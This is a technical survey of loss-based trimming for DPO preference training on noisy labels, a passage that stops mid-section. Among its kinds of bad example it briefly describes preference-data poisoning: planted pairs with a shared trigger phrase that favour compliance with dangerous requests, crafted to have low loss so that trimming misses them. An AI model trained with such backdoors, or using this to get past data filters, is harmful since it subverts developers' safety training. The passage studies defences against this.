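# Loss-based sample selection for training on low-quality preference data

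## Preference fine-tuning and the kinds of bad example

Loss-based sample selection is a way of training a model on data of uneven quality. The training program computes a loss for each example, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the example's target. Ordinary training uses all the examples, while loss-based selection leaves out those with the highest loss, in the hope that the examples the model fits badly are the faulty ones. The idea is older than language models, and researchers now apply it to preference data, which is used to teach these models which answers people prefer.

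Developers train a language model on preferences after it has learned to predict text and been fine-tuned on written demonstrations of good answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human annotators or another model provide the labels. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from the pairs to score responses, and the language model then learns to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model and became one of the most widely used preference-tuning methods.

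### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO uses two copies of the same model. One, the reference model, stays frozen as it was at the start of preference training, and the other is trained.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, q, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues read that equation backwards. If p is the trained model's probability for a response, the reward it implies is β log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another is σ(difference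 in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the difference the prompt term cancels. What remains is the margin:

s = β × ( log( p(chosen) / p(rejected) ) − log( q(chosen) / q(rejected) ) )

The loss on the pair is −log σ(s), where σ(s) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the recorded label. The loss is therefore small when the model's preference matches the label and large when it does not.

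Training follows the gradient of this loss, which for one pair has the size and direction of

β × σ(−s) × ( ∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected) )

with a minus sign in front. A step against the gradient makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor σ(−s), the gradient weight, sets how hard the pair pulls. Three cases give a feel for it.

| Margin s | Loss | Gradient weight | Probability the model gives the label |
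|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 12% |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels are least plausible under the model. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also emphasizes wrong labels. A misranked pair at s = −2 gets about seven times the weight of a well-ranked pair at s = 2. The weight never exceeds 1, so a single badly misranked pair cannot dominate training through its weight alone, but a group of them can have a large effect. If a fifth of the pairs are at −2 and the rest are at 2, the misranked fifth supplies about 65 percent of the total weight. Removing the weight is not a simple fix, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the model could degenerate.

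At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, and this loss can't be used to rank pairs until training has changed the model. The margin also measures only the change from the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1, the log-ratio of chosen to rejected is −30 under the reference model, and training raises it to −10. The margin is then 2 and the loss is only 0.127, although the trained model still assigns the rejected response a far higher probability than the chosen one.

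In *SimPO*, a later variant, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) drop the reference model and score each response by β times its average log-probability per token. Their loss trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed target margin γ. They had observed that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

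### Five kinds of low-quality example

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data, describes a dataset as a mixture of good and low-quality examples. An example is low-quality if its prompt or responses are poor, its label is unreliable, or both. This definition is too coarse for judging a selection rule, because these faults produce different losses and need different remedies. It also leaves out well-written, reliably labeled examples that the model cannot learn.

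The most obvious fault is a swapped label. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) reports real cases in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response talks about board games again, while the rejected one proposes dancing, hiking and cooking together. In this report, "wrong label" means a label that contradicts the preference it was meant to record, as this one does. If a model can already recognize helpful answers to some degree, its loss on such an example should stay high.

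In a near-tie, annotators have hardly any preference to record. In another pair from the same dataset, about places to visit in San Diego, the chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. Which is better depends on the tourist. Such pairs are common. Human annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) judged 30.9 percent of the pairs they compared to be equal, and about 60 percent of the feedback could give contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators compared two responses or rated each one separately. DPO cannot express a tie. Its loss keeps falling as the margin between the responses grows, so training widens the margin even when readers barely see a difference.

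Sometimes both responses are bad. A user in HH-RLHF asks about the best time to burgle a neighbour's house, and both answers treat it as a practical question. Annotators had to pick one because they had no "both are bad" option. Factual errors cause the same problem. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found an inaccurate answer in the chosen response in over 40 percent of them. Loss is a poor guide to such examples because a model can learn quickly and at low loss to prefer one bad answer to another. Swapping the label would not help either.

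A pair can also be a hard example, one with a correct label that the model learns late or not at all. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof, both responses run to a page, and the rejected one divides by a quantity that may be zero. The label is right, but a small model that cannot follow the argument has no basis for preferring the chosen response, so the margin stays low. Hard examples may also harm training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) attributes a 9.4 percent loss in win rate to training on overly difficult examples, in experiments with four starting models on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels derive from GPT-4's scores. However, the paper identified difficult examples by their high validation loss, which a wrong label can also raise.

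Finally, an attacker may have planted the pair. For example, a contributor might submit prompts that all end in the same odd phrase, each with a chosen response that complies with a dangerous request and a rejected response that declines it. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists adversarial feedback, annotator error and low effort among the sources of bad labels. Unlike a mistaken or careless annotator, an attacker writes the text as well as the label and can choose text that is easy for the model to learn, which matters for selection by loss.

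### How many labels are wrong

The noise rate is the share of examples with wrong labels. Papers in this literature often cite a rate of 20 to 40 percent. Cao and colleagues, who weight each pair by the estimated chance that its label is correct, use this figure to motivate their work. They take it from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who collected it from earlier papers. For human labellers, Gao and colleagues list 19 to 37 percent, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023).

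Zheng and colleagues measured how often people agreed with each other, not how often their labels were wrong. They asked 58 people to compare answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Two people judging the same question agreed 81 percent of the time excluding ties and 63 percent including them, so the disagreement rates were 19 and 37 percent. Gao and colleagues describe the labellers as crowd workers, but most were graduate students whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts.

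Even if each question has a right answer, the rate at which two labellers disagree overstates the error rate of either. If each labeller errs independently at a rate e on a question with two options, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 19 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 11 percent. Some of the disagreement was surely error, though the rest may be taste. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning, and in 34 percent of these cases the labeller was willing to switch.

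The other entries in the collection are similar. The 22 percent figure for AI labels on summaries corresponds to the 78 percent agreement with human preferences in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). That paper itself calls human judgement noisy, so the figure measures how often two fallible sources of labels disagree.

A more direct estimate requires relabelling data. Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part, and had three members of their laboratory relabel each pair. The majority judged the rejected response better in 25 percent of cases and both responses bad in another 25 percent. With a sample of this size, the true value of the first figure could easily be 18 or 32 percent, and the three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yeh and colleagues attributed just 2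 percent of the pairs on which the three disagreed to plain mislabelling, and almost all the rest to subjective questions and differing criteria or thresholds.

Newer estimates of label noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 3.58 percent for HelpSteer, 6.09 for UltraFeedback, 38.97 for HH-RLHF and 47.77 for SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The SHP figure is hard to accept as a rate of random error. If nearly half the labels were random mistakes, no model could agree with them much more than half the time, yet one reward model in the collection by Gao and colleagues disagrees with SHP in only 26.3 percent of cases. The estimate for UltraFeedback also depends on the judge. *Optimal Transport* puts its noise at about 6 percent, but *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independently trained reward model matched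 about 75 percent of the labels and that human agreement with them was 59 to 68 percent.

A more basic problem is that the annotator may have no stable preference for a label to contradict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts. The median annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these comparisons in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. "Twenty to forty percent" is therefore a fair summary of how often judges of preference data disagree. It is probably too high as an estimate of the share of labels a selection rule should remove from some datasets, and it isn't well established for any of them.

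### What controlled noise does to a model

Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment that most later papers cite as evidence of the harm from noisy labels, though it is small by present standards. They used DPO to align T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model as a "gold" reward model and treated its preferences as correct. The small model wrote eight responses per prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They then corrupted the labels in one of three ways. Random noise flips each label with a fixed probability. Stochastic noise flips a label more often the closer the two gold scores are. Gaussian noise adds an error to each score before comparing them, as an imperfect reward model would.

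The measure of success was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the aligned model's response above the starting model's. The win rate fell as noise rose, and at equal rates the three types of noise lowered it by about the same amount. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points; above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Cao and colleagues cite only the steep part of this curve, but most of the estimates above fall on the gentle part. Even at 45 percent noise, the aligned model beat the starting model more often than not, and training made the model worse only when the labels were fully random.

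Gao and colleagues then tried a larger β and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) as remedies, but these did not help and sometimes hurt performance. They also tried filtering, computing a confidence for each pair from the difference between its gold scores and keeping only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 brought consistent gains under stochastic and Gaussian noise, although it discarded more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance suffered. On random flips, the filter failed at every threshold, and the noise rate among the remaining pairs did not change.

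A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, which implies that the filter used the gold model's confidence in whichever response it preferred, regardless of the label. The filter therefore discarded near-ties, where stochastic and Gaussian noise concentrate their errors but random noise does not. Loss depends on the direction of the label, so a flipped pair with a wide gap in quality should have a conspicuously high loss. The filter's failure therefore does not show that selection by loss would fail. Its successes do not carry over either, because its scores came from the model that defined the true preferences, and nobody has such a model in practice.

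Random flips are still a common test. The experiments in *PLC-DPO* (2026) swap the chosen and rejected responses of each UltraFeedback pair with a probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent. These swaps add to any errors already in the dataset, so the 0 percent condition should not be treated as clean. There is less evidence on naturally occurring errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses a separately trained reward model to judge each pair. It reports that removing pairs whose labels disagreed with the reward model improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

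### The case for trimming, premise by premise

Trimming means giving zero weight to the examples with the highest loss, or with the highest value of some other stated score. Its appeal is that it needs no gold model and no second round of annotation, because training computes the loss anyway. Some versions trim across the whole dataset, others only among pairs whose label the reference model disputes. Either way the argument for it rests on five premises:

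1. Bad examples do harm. For swapped labels the controlled experiments support this, with modest harm at low noise rates and severe harm near 50 percent. They do not test pairs of two bad responses or planted pairs.
2. A high loss reveals them. This is plausible for a swapped label with a clear gap in quality. It is doubtful for two bad responses, and it depends on when one looks, since all DPO losses start out equal.
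3. What the rule removes is wrong and not merely hard. A correct label on a difficult proof and a false label on an easy question can have the same margin, and the loss is a function of the margin alone.
4. Removal beats milder treatment. A trainer could also cap the pull of an extreme pair, reduce its weight or reverse its label, and each of these keeps some of the information that trimming throws away.
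5. Nobody has adapted the data to the rule. An attacker who knows that high-loss pairs will disappear has every reason to plant pairs with a low loss.

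## What trimming the loss does and what it guarantees

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the summed loss over all n examples as small as possible. Trimming adds a second choice. The trainer fixes a number h below n, then looks for the parameters and the set S of h examples that together give the smallest sum:

minimize, over θ and over all sets S of h examples: the sum of loss(i, θ) for i in S

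For any given θ, the best set is the h examples with the lowest loss. The other n − h add nothing to the trimmed loss, however badly the model fits them. The formula has no term for whether a label is wrong, so minimising it over θ as well selects the h examples that a single model can fit best. Those are the good examples only if the good examples agree with each other better than the bad ones do.

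### Least trimmed squares and the breakdown point

The objective comes from regression. Least squares fits a line by minimizing the sum of squared residuals, the gaps between the observed values and the line. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) measured an estimator's sensitivity to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that has to be replaced with arbitrary values before the estimate can move arbitrarily far. For least squares it is 1/n, because a single outlier among n points can move the line that far. The highest possible value is about 50 percent, since beyond that nobody can tell which part of the sample is good.

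Rousseeuw mainly proposed minimizing the median of the squared residuals, but in the same paper he also described least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. When h is just above half of n, least trimmed squares also has a breakdown point near 50 percent, and its estimates converge faster than those of the median method as n grows. A larger h uses more of the data but tolerates fewer outliers. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) gives h = 0.75n as a typical choice, which withstands up to 25 percent outliers.

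Fitting once and deleting the worst-fitting points can remove good data, as one of Rousseeuw's examples shows. He generated 30 points along the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad points around x = 7, y = 2. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, which has the wrong sign, while the median method gave 0.97. The cluster had pulled the least-squares line towards itself, so good points had the largest residuals and would have been trimmed first.

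A high breakdown point rules out an arbitrarily large error, but the estimate can still be badly wrong. *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression* (2025) gives an example with seven points in which the line y = 0 has a lower trimmed loss than the better line y = x, whether the objective keeps four points or five. A better search would not help there. In another example from the same paper, with 160 points and 30 percent contamination, least trimmed squares did about as badly as least squares. Rousseeuw himself regarded a good breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a robust method.

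### Alternating between selecting and fitting

Finding the exact best set takes a lot of computation. A dataset of 100 examples has about 2.4 × 10²³ different sets of 75, and the problem is hard in general even when fitting a straight line. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) still develops a branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole groups of candidate sets at once.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, settled for an approximate procedure that works with any model that has a loss. They had noticed that image models trained on partly bad data were more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones, especially in the first passes through the data. (Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, relies on the same pattern.) Their procedure has four steps:

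1. Fit the model to all n examples. This step is optional.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current model and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
3. Train on the kept examples, starting either from the current parameters or from fresh random ones.
4. Go back to step 2 with all n examples, including those left out before, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the model is a single number, the loss is squared distance, and the data are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0. The fit to all five points is their mean, 2.0. The point 6.0 has the largest loss, 16, and no other point has a loss above 1.21. Dropping 6.0 and refitting gives 1.0. The next round keeps the same four points, so the procedure stops, in this case at the best solution.

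If each refit is exact, neither selecting nor fitting can raise the trimmed loss. Selection picks the samples with the lowest total loss under the current model, and fitting then minimizes the total loss on those samples. The procedure therefore converges, but it may converge to the wrong solution.

The procedure can get stuck at a bad local solution, one that no single step improves even though a much better one exists. In one example, the data are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the procedure keeps three points and starts with an estimate of 10. The two tens have zero loss and each zero has a loss of 100, so it keeps both tens and one zero. Their mean, 6.67, becomes the new estimate. A ten now has a loss of about 11 and a zero about 44, so the procedure keeps the same three points and the estimate stays at 6.67. The trimmed loss is about 67, although an estimate of 0 would fit the three zeros exactly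 and bring it down to zero.

The outcome depends on the starting point. Any start below 5 leads to 0, and any start above 5 leads to 6.67. Fitting all five points first gives 4, which is on the right side, but Rousseeuw's cluster shows that a fit to all the points can also put the start on the wrong side. The outcome also depends on the share of bad points. If only one of the five points is a ten, a start at 10 gives 3.33 after one round and 0 after the next, so the procedure no longer gets stuck at the wrong answer.

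All DPO losses start out equal, so a trainer has to train on every pair, including those with wrong labels, before ranking any. The model that makes the first selection has therefore already learned something from the pairs it is supposed to reject. To guard against this in their image experiments, Shen and Sanghavi restarted the network from random weights in every round, so that it would be less likely to stay in a bad solution. On the harder dataset, they also stopped training early in the first four rounds, before the network could memorize the bad labels.

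### What the theorems promise

Shen and Sanghavi proved their guarantee for models that are linear in fixed features. For a neural network, this would mean freezing every layer except the last. They assumed that only the outputs are corrupted and never the inputs, that every large enough subset of the examples determines all the parameters well, that the share of clean examples exceeds some threshold, and that the trainer keeps a smaller share than the clean one. The error, meaning the distance from the true parameters, then obeys

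next error ≤ κ × current error + c₁ × √κ × σ + a sampling term

where σ is the size of the ordinary noise in the clean outputs and κ is at most 1/2, even when the bad outputs are arbitrary. The first term at least halves in each round, so the influence of the start disappears quickly. The middle term remains, however much data the trainer collects. In simulations with large noise, Shen and Sanghavi found that the error indeed stopped falling as the sample grew. A plausible reason is that a bad output lying within the ordinary noise looks just like a good one, and a larger dataset contains more of both.

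Their result for mixed data is weaker, but that setting is probably closer to preference data. In it, the bad examples follow a consistent rule, as they might if one group of annotators rewarded short answers and another rewarded long ones. The procedure converges to one group's rule if it keeps fewer examples than that group supplied and starts much closer to that rule than to any other. It does not ensure that this is the group whose preferences the developer wanted.

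In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) later analyzed almost the same alternating procedure when an adversary changes a share ε of the labels. For linear regression, they reduced the error bound from order σ to order σ × ε × log(1/ε), which is close to the lowest error any method can achieve. Ignoring constants, the factor multiplying σ is about 0.05 when 1 percent of labels are corrupt and 0.23 when 10 percent are. They also showed that every point where the procedure can stop is near the truth, so it cannot get stuck at a bad local solution.

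These results hold only when ε is below a small constant and the inputs have no heavy tails, so they don't contradict the example with two tens among five points. They also extend to binomial regression, whose simplest case, logistic regression, has the same form of loss as DPO. But the DPO margin is computed by a whole language model, so it isn't linear in the parameters as it is in logistic regression.

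For more general models, *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) analyses the region of starting points from which gradient descent reaches the solution that clean data would give. Outliers shrink this region, and giving less weight to badly fitted examples widens it again. The paper states this dependence on the starting point as a theorem, though its method reweights examples smoothly instead of cutting them. The authors also tried to derive the share of outliers that training can tolerate, like the breakdown point in regression, but found an explicit relation hard to obtain.

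### How well it worked on images

Deep networks violate the assumptions of the linear theory, so Shen and Sanghavi also tested the procedure on image classifiers. They deliberately mislabeled 40 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, giving all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label. Accuracy was 62 percent with ordinary training, 81 percent with trimming, and 90 percent with training on the clean images alone. Trimming repeatedly helped much more than trimming once. On a small subset of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the same kind and share of errors, one round of trimming raised accuracy from 67 to 74 percent, and five rounds raised it to 85 percent.

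In these tests the trainers set α five points below the true share of clean labels, which nobody knows for a real preference dataset. Some of the most striking results also depend on having ten classes. With only 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels correct and the rest random, trimming still raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, because random errors scatter over nine wrong classes and the correct class remains the most common label. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so once more than half of similar pairs are mislabeled, a method that selects the largest consistent group will keep the wrong labels.

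### Trimming within a batch

The alternating procedure requires computing the loss of every example before selecting which ones to train on. In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) instead select examples within each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on a few random examples at a time. Each step draws k examples at random, computes their losses, and updates the model on the one with the lowest loss. With k = 1, this is ordinary SGD.

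The rule never permanently excludes an example. It changes how often each one is picked, and the effect depends entirely on how the current model ranks the outliers. If 20 percent of the data are outliers, the chance that a step uses one is as follows.

| Examples drawn per step | Outliers have the highest losses | Outliers have the lowest losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
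| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A larger k therefore reinforces the model's current fit. It almost eliminates the outliers when the model is near the right solution, but makes them dominate when the model is near a bad one.

Shah and colleagues worked out when the bad solutions disappear in a simple case, where the model is a single number, all clean examples have their lowest loss at one point, and all outliers have theirs at another. Here κ now stands for the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest loss curve in the data. The bad solutions disappear if the chance of picking an outlier, in the worst case of the right-hand column, stays below 1/(1 + κ√κ). With k = 2 and equally steep curves, up to about 29 percent of the data can be outliers. If the steepest curve is four times as steep as the shallowest, the limit falls to less than 6 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so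 training may succeed when it isn't met, but the result then depends again on where training starts.

For neural networks they used a batched version that keeps a fixed share of each batch. With 40 percent of labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 72 to 94 percent on MNIST but only from 52.4 to 53.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where training on clean data alone gave 84 percent.

Trimming within a batch adds little computation, because the trainer has to compute those losses anyway, and the losses always come from the current model. But it removes the same number of examples from every batch, even though the number of bad ones varies. Suppose that 20 percent of the data are bad, that every bad example has a higher loss than every good one, and that the trainer drops the two highest-loss examples from each batch of ten. Dropping the highest-loss 20 percent of the whole dataset would remove exactly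 the bad examples. With batch trimming, about 32 percent of batches contain more than two bad examples, so some survive, and about 38 percent contain fewer than two, so the trainer drops some good ones. On average, about 6 percent of the kept examples are still bad. With batches of 100, trimmed at the same rate, the figure falls to about 2 percent.

Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed a rule that draws k examples, keeps the share q with the lowest losses, and updates on one of these at random. Keeping only one example gives the method of Shah and colleagues, and keeping all of them gives ordinary SGD. Intermediate settings often did better than either. In one experiment, they fitted a cubic curve to 200 points, 5 percent of them badly corrupted, and ranked all the points at every step. Keeping 95 percent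 recovered the curve better than SGD did. Keeping only the lowest-loss point stalled almost immediately, because that point already had a loss near zero and so produced almost no update. In DPO, too, the model learns least from the pairs with the lowest loss.

Haddock and colleagues also proved that their method can tolerate some outliers among the kept examples. An outlier that passes the filter must have a fairly low loss, and under their smoothness assumptions a low loss limits how far the outlier can move the model. But to guarantee this at every step, each step must draw more than twice as many examples as there are outliers in the whole dataset. For 60,000 preference pairs with 12,000 wrong labels, that would mean drawing over 24,000 pairs per step, far more than a normal DPO batch.

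For smaller batches, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If every good example has a lower loss than every bad one, the probability of updating on a bad example is at most exp(−2k(g − q)²), where k is the batch size, g is the share of good examples in the data, and q is the share of each batch kept, which must be below g. With g = 0.8 and k = 32, keeping half of each batch gives a bound of 0.3 percent, but keeping three quarters gives 85 percent, which is too weak to be useful. A trainer with small batches therefore has to remove noticeably more than the noise rate to be safe, and most of the extra examples removed will be good.

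The 2026 analysis replaces the advice to pick the lowest-loss examples with a trade-off between safety and progress, but its proofs assume that the loss on each good example is convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters) and reaches zero at the true solution. The loss is not convex for language models. It also can't reach zero on all good preference data, because when annotators genuinely disagree about similar pairs, no model can have a loss near zero on both labels.

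### The cost of trimming good data

Trimming also removes correct examples. Suppose five customers have correctly recorded waits of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 minutes. The mean is 3. Dropping the farthest point and refitting gives 1.5, and the procedure stops there, so deleting the one long wait has halved the average. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example with the value 6.0, but the 9 belongs to the legitimate tail of the data, the rare but real cases far from the centre.

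More data would not correct this bias. Shen and Sanghavi proved that the average loss of the exact trimmed solution approaches that of the true solution as the dataset grows, but they had to assume that the true parameters also minimize the trimmed loss. This assumption is false for the waiting times.

In preference data, the high-loss tail includes minority opinions. Suppose that for ten similar pairs, eight annotators choose the more detailed answer and two choose the shorter one, and all ten report real preferences. The best fit to all ten labels gives the detailed answer a probability of 80 percent, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. The loss is then 0.22 on each majority label and 1.61 on each minority label. Trimming one pair in ten removes a minority label and raises the fitted probability to 89 percent. Trimming two in ten removes both, leaving unanimous labels. Training then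 widens the margin for as long as it runs, pushing the probability toward 100 percent even though a fifth of the annotators preferred the shorter answer.

In the image experiments, removing slightly too much data made accuracy worse than removing none. On the MNIST subset with 10 percent systematic label errors, ordinary training reached 92.4 percent accuracy. Shen and Sanghavi raised this to 92.7 percent by removing 15 percent of the images, but removing 20 percent lowered it to 91.1 and removing 25 percent lowered it to 90.6. The subset was a twentieth of MNIST, so each lost image probably mattered more than it would in a large dataset.

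The right amount to trim therefore depends on the noise rate, which is poorly known for preference data. If the low estimate of 6 percent for UltraFeedback is right and a trainer removes 25 percent of the pairs, then at least three quarters of the removed pairs had correct labels, even if every mislabeled pair has a higher loss than every correctly labeled one.

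## Whether a high loss reveals a wrong label

A wrong label produces a high loss only while the model has learned the correct preference but has not yet memorized the wrong label. How long this lasts depends on the order in which the model learns and how often it trains on each pair.

### Regular examples first, exceptions later

A large network can fit labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that ordinary image networks can learn to reproduce random labels on their training images almost perfectly. After training that long, a wrong label has as low a loss as a right one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks usually fit the regular examples first and memorise the exceptions later.

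The DPO gradient weights show how such an order can arise. Take 100 similar pairs, 95 with correct labels and 5 with reversed ones, and suppose one shared feature of the responses moves all the margins together, to s for the correct pairs and −s for the reversed ones. At the start every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the correct pairs pull with a total weight of 47.5 and the reversed ones with 2.5. At s = 2 the totals are 11.3 and 4.4. At s = 2.94 both are 4.75, and the shared feature stops moving. Each reversed pair now has a loss of 3.0 and each correct pair a loss of 0.05, so a selection rule could easily separate them. But training can still lower the total loss by using whatever sets each reversed pair apart, such as an unusual name in the prompt, and the gap in loss disappears as it does so.

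Two methods from 2018 select examples while correctly and incorrectly labelled ones still differ in loss. In *MentorNet*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues train a second network that uses an example's loss and the stage of training, among other inputs, to set the example's weight in training the main network. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues train two networks from different random starting weights, and each picks the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. The networks keep every example at first and then drop a growing share, up to the estimated noise rate, because losses carry little information early in training and reflect memorisation later.

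*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to preferences in experiments with simulated robots. A reward model learns from comparisons between short clips of a robot's movements. A scripted teacher labels the comparisons using the true reward, then reverses a known share of the labels. RIME keeps a comparison if the reward model's prediction is close enough to the label, which for a two-way choice is the same as requiring the loss to be below a threshold. The threshold is loose early in training and tightens later, and RIME reverses the labels that diverge most from the predictions instead of dropping them. With these label errors, the robots learned better under RIME than under earlier methods. However, the reward model in these experiments trains repeatedly on the same comparisons, while a language model may train on each preference pair only once.

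### How a selector confirms its own mistakes

Co-teaching uses two networks because one network that selects its own training data reinforces its early errors. Suppose that after a few steps a mislabelled pair has a margin of 0.3. The rule keeps it, and each update on it raises its margin, which makes it more likely to be kept in later rounds. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of −0.3 is dropped and can return only if training on other pairs raises its margin. A second network with a different starting point may give the mislabelled pair a high loss and so exclude it from the first network's training data. This protection is partial because the two networks learn from the same data, grow more alike, and share any mistake that comes from the data. Training two copies also doubles the computation, which is a serious drawback with a large language model.

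Recent DPO methods usually train one model, in which case the feedback can also work through the size of the margins. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each pair a reliability weight, which falls when the model contradicts the label. Lowering these weights leaves a more consistent dataset, so the next fit produces larger margins and a fixed cutoff flags more pairs each time. For instance, if every margin doubles, a pair at −0.6 moves to −1.2 and falls below a cutoff of −1, although its rank hasn't changed. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the margins by a robust measure of their spread before applying the cutoff.

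*PLC-DPO*, which treats each pair's label as right, reversed or a tie, also rescales the margins but subtracts their running mean first. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a score of −1, which counts against its label even though the model agrees with that label. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues do not subtract the mean.

Trimming a fixed share avoids the problem of growing margins, because doubling every margin leaves the ranking unchanged. But neither rescaling nor ranking helps with a wrong label that the model has already learned, since its margin is positive. Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method in a model linear in fixed features, but it requires an initial fit that points in the right direction. Their objective would fit the data equally well if every label and every reliability judgement were reversed. Starting from an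 ordinary DPO fit selects the version in which most labels are right. That assumption is sensible, but it cannot be confirmed from the losses.

### The window in a single pass

In the first pass over the data, the training program computes each pair's loss before updating the model on that pair, so the model can't yet have memorised the label unless the dataset contains near-copies. Memorisation is therefore a smaller danger in one-epoch fine-tuning than it was for the image networks of 2018. The greater difficulty is that DPO losses all start out equal and take time to become informative.

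For this reason *PLC-DPO* begins with ordinary DPO and then phases in its corrections. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a warm-up on their method, FA-DPO, which alternates between training the language model and training a small model that estimates each label's chance of being reversed. Their warm-up consisted of training the estimator before using it to correct the language model. They reversed 20 percent of the labels in HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's preference data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses, and measured accuracy as the share of clean test pairs on which the model favoured the chosen response. Across three training schedules, accuracy was 77 to 85 percent without the warm-up and 97 to 99 percent with it. The win rate against the starting model also rose under every schedule, in one case from 53 to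 83 percent. Correcting labels too early evidently does harm, although the test measured the final model and not how well the losses separated wrong labels from correct ones at each step.

If training makes a single pass over the data and the warm-up takes a tenth of it, about a tenth of the wrong labels enter training at full weight. A second epoch would allow the trainer to rank every pair with a partly trained model, but by then the model may have begun to memorise the labels. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the DPO losses of clean and mislabelled pairs after one and two epochs of training Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. The two loss distributions were similar after the first epoch and more similar after the second.

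Their win rates fit this pattern. When they flipped 20 percent of the TL;DR labels, DPO's win rate with Mistral-7B fell from 56.8 percent after one epoch to 48.6 percent after three. With Llama-2-7B it fell from 42.4 to 39.2 percent, but without added flips it rose from 49.0 to 53.6 percent between the first and second epochs. Since extra epochs lowered win rates on the noisier labels, the useful window for DPO on noisy preferences probably lies within the first epoch or shortly after it.

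### ROPO's case against the DPO loss

ROPO (Robust Preference Optimization) combines trimming with a different training loss. Liang and colleagues changed the loss because they believe the DPO loss cannot separate mislabelled pairs from clean ones, even though the equivalent loss can in image classification.

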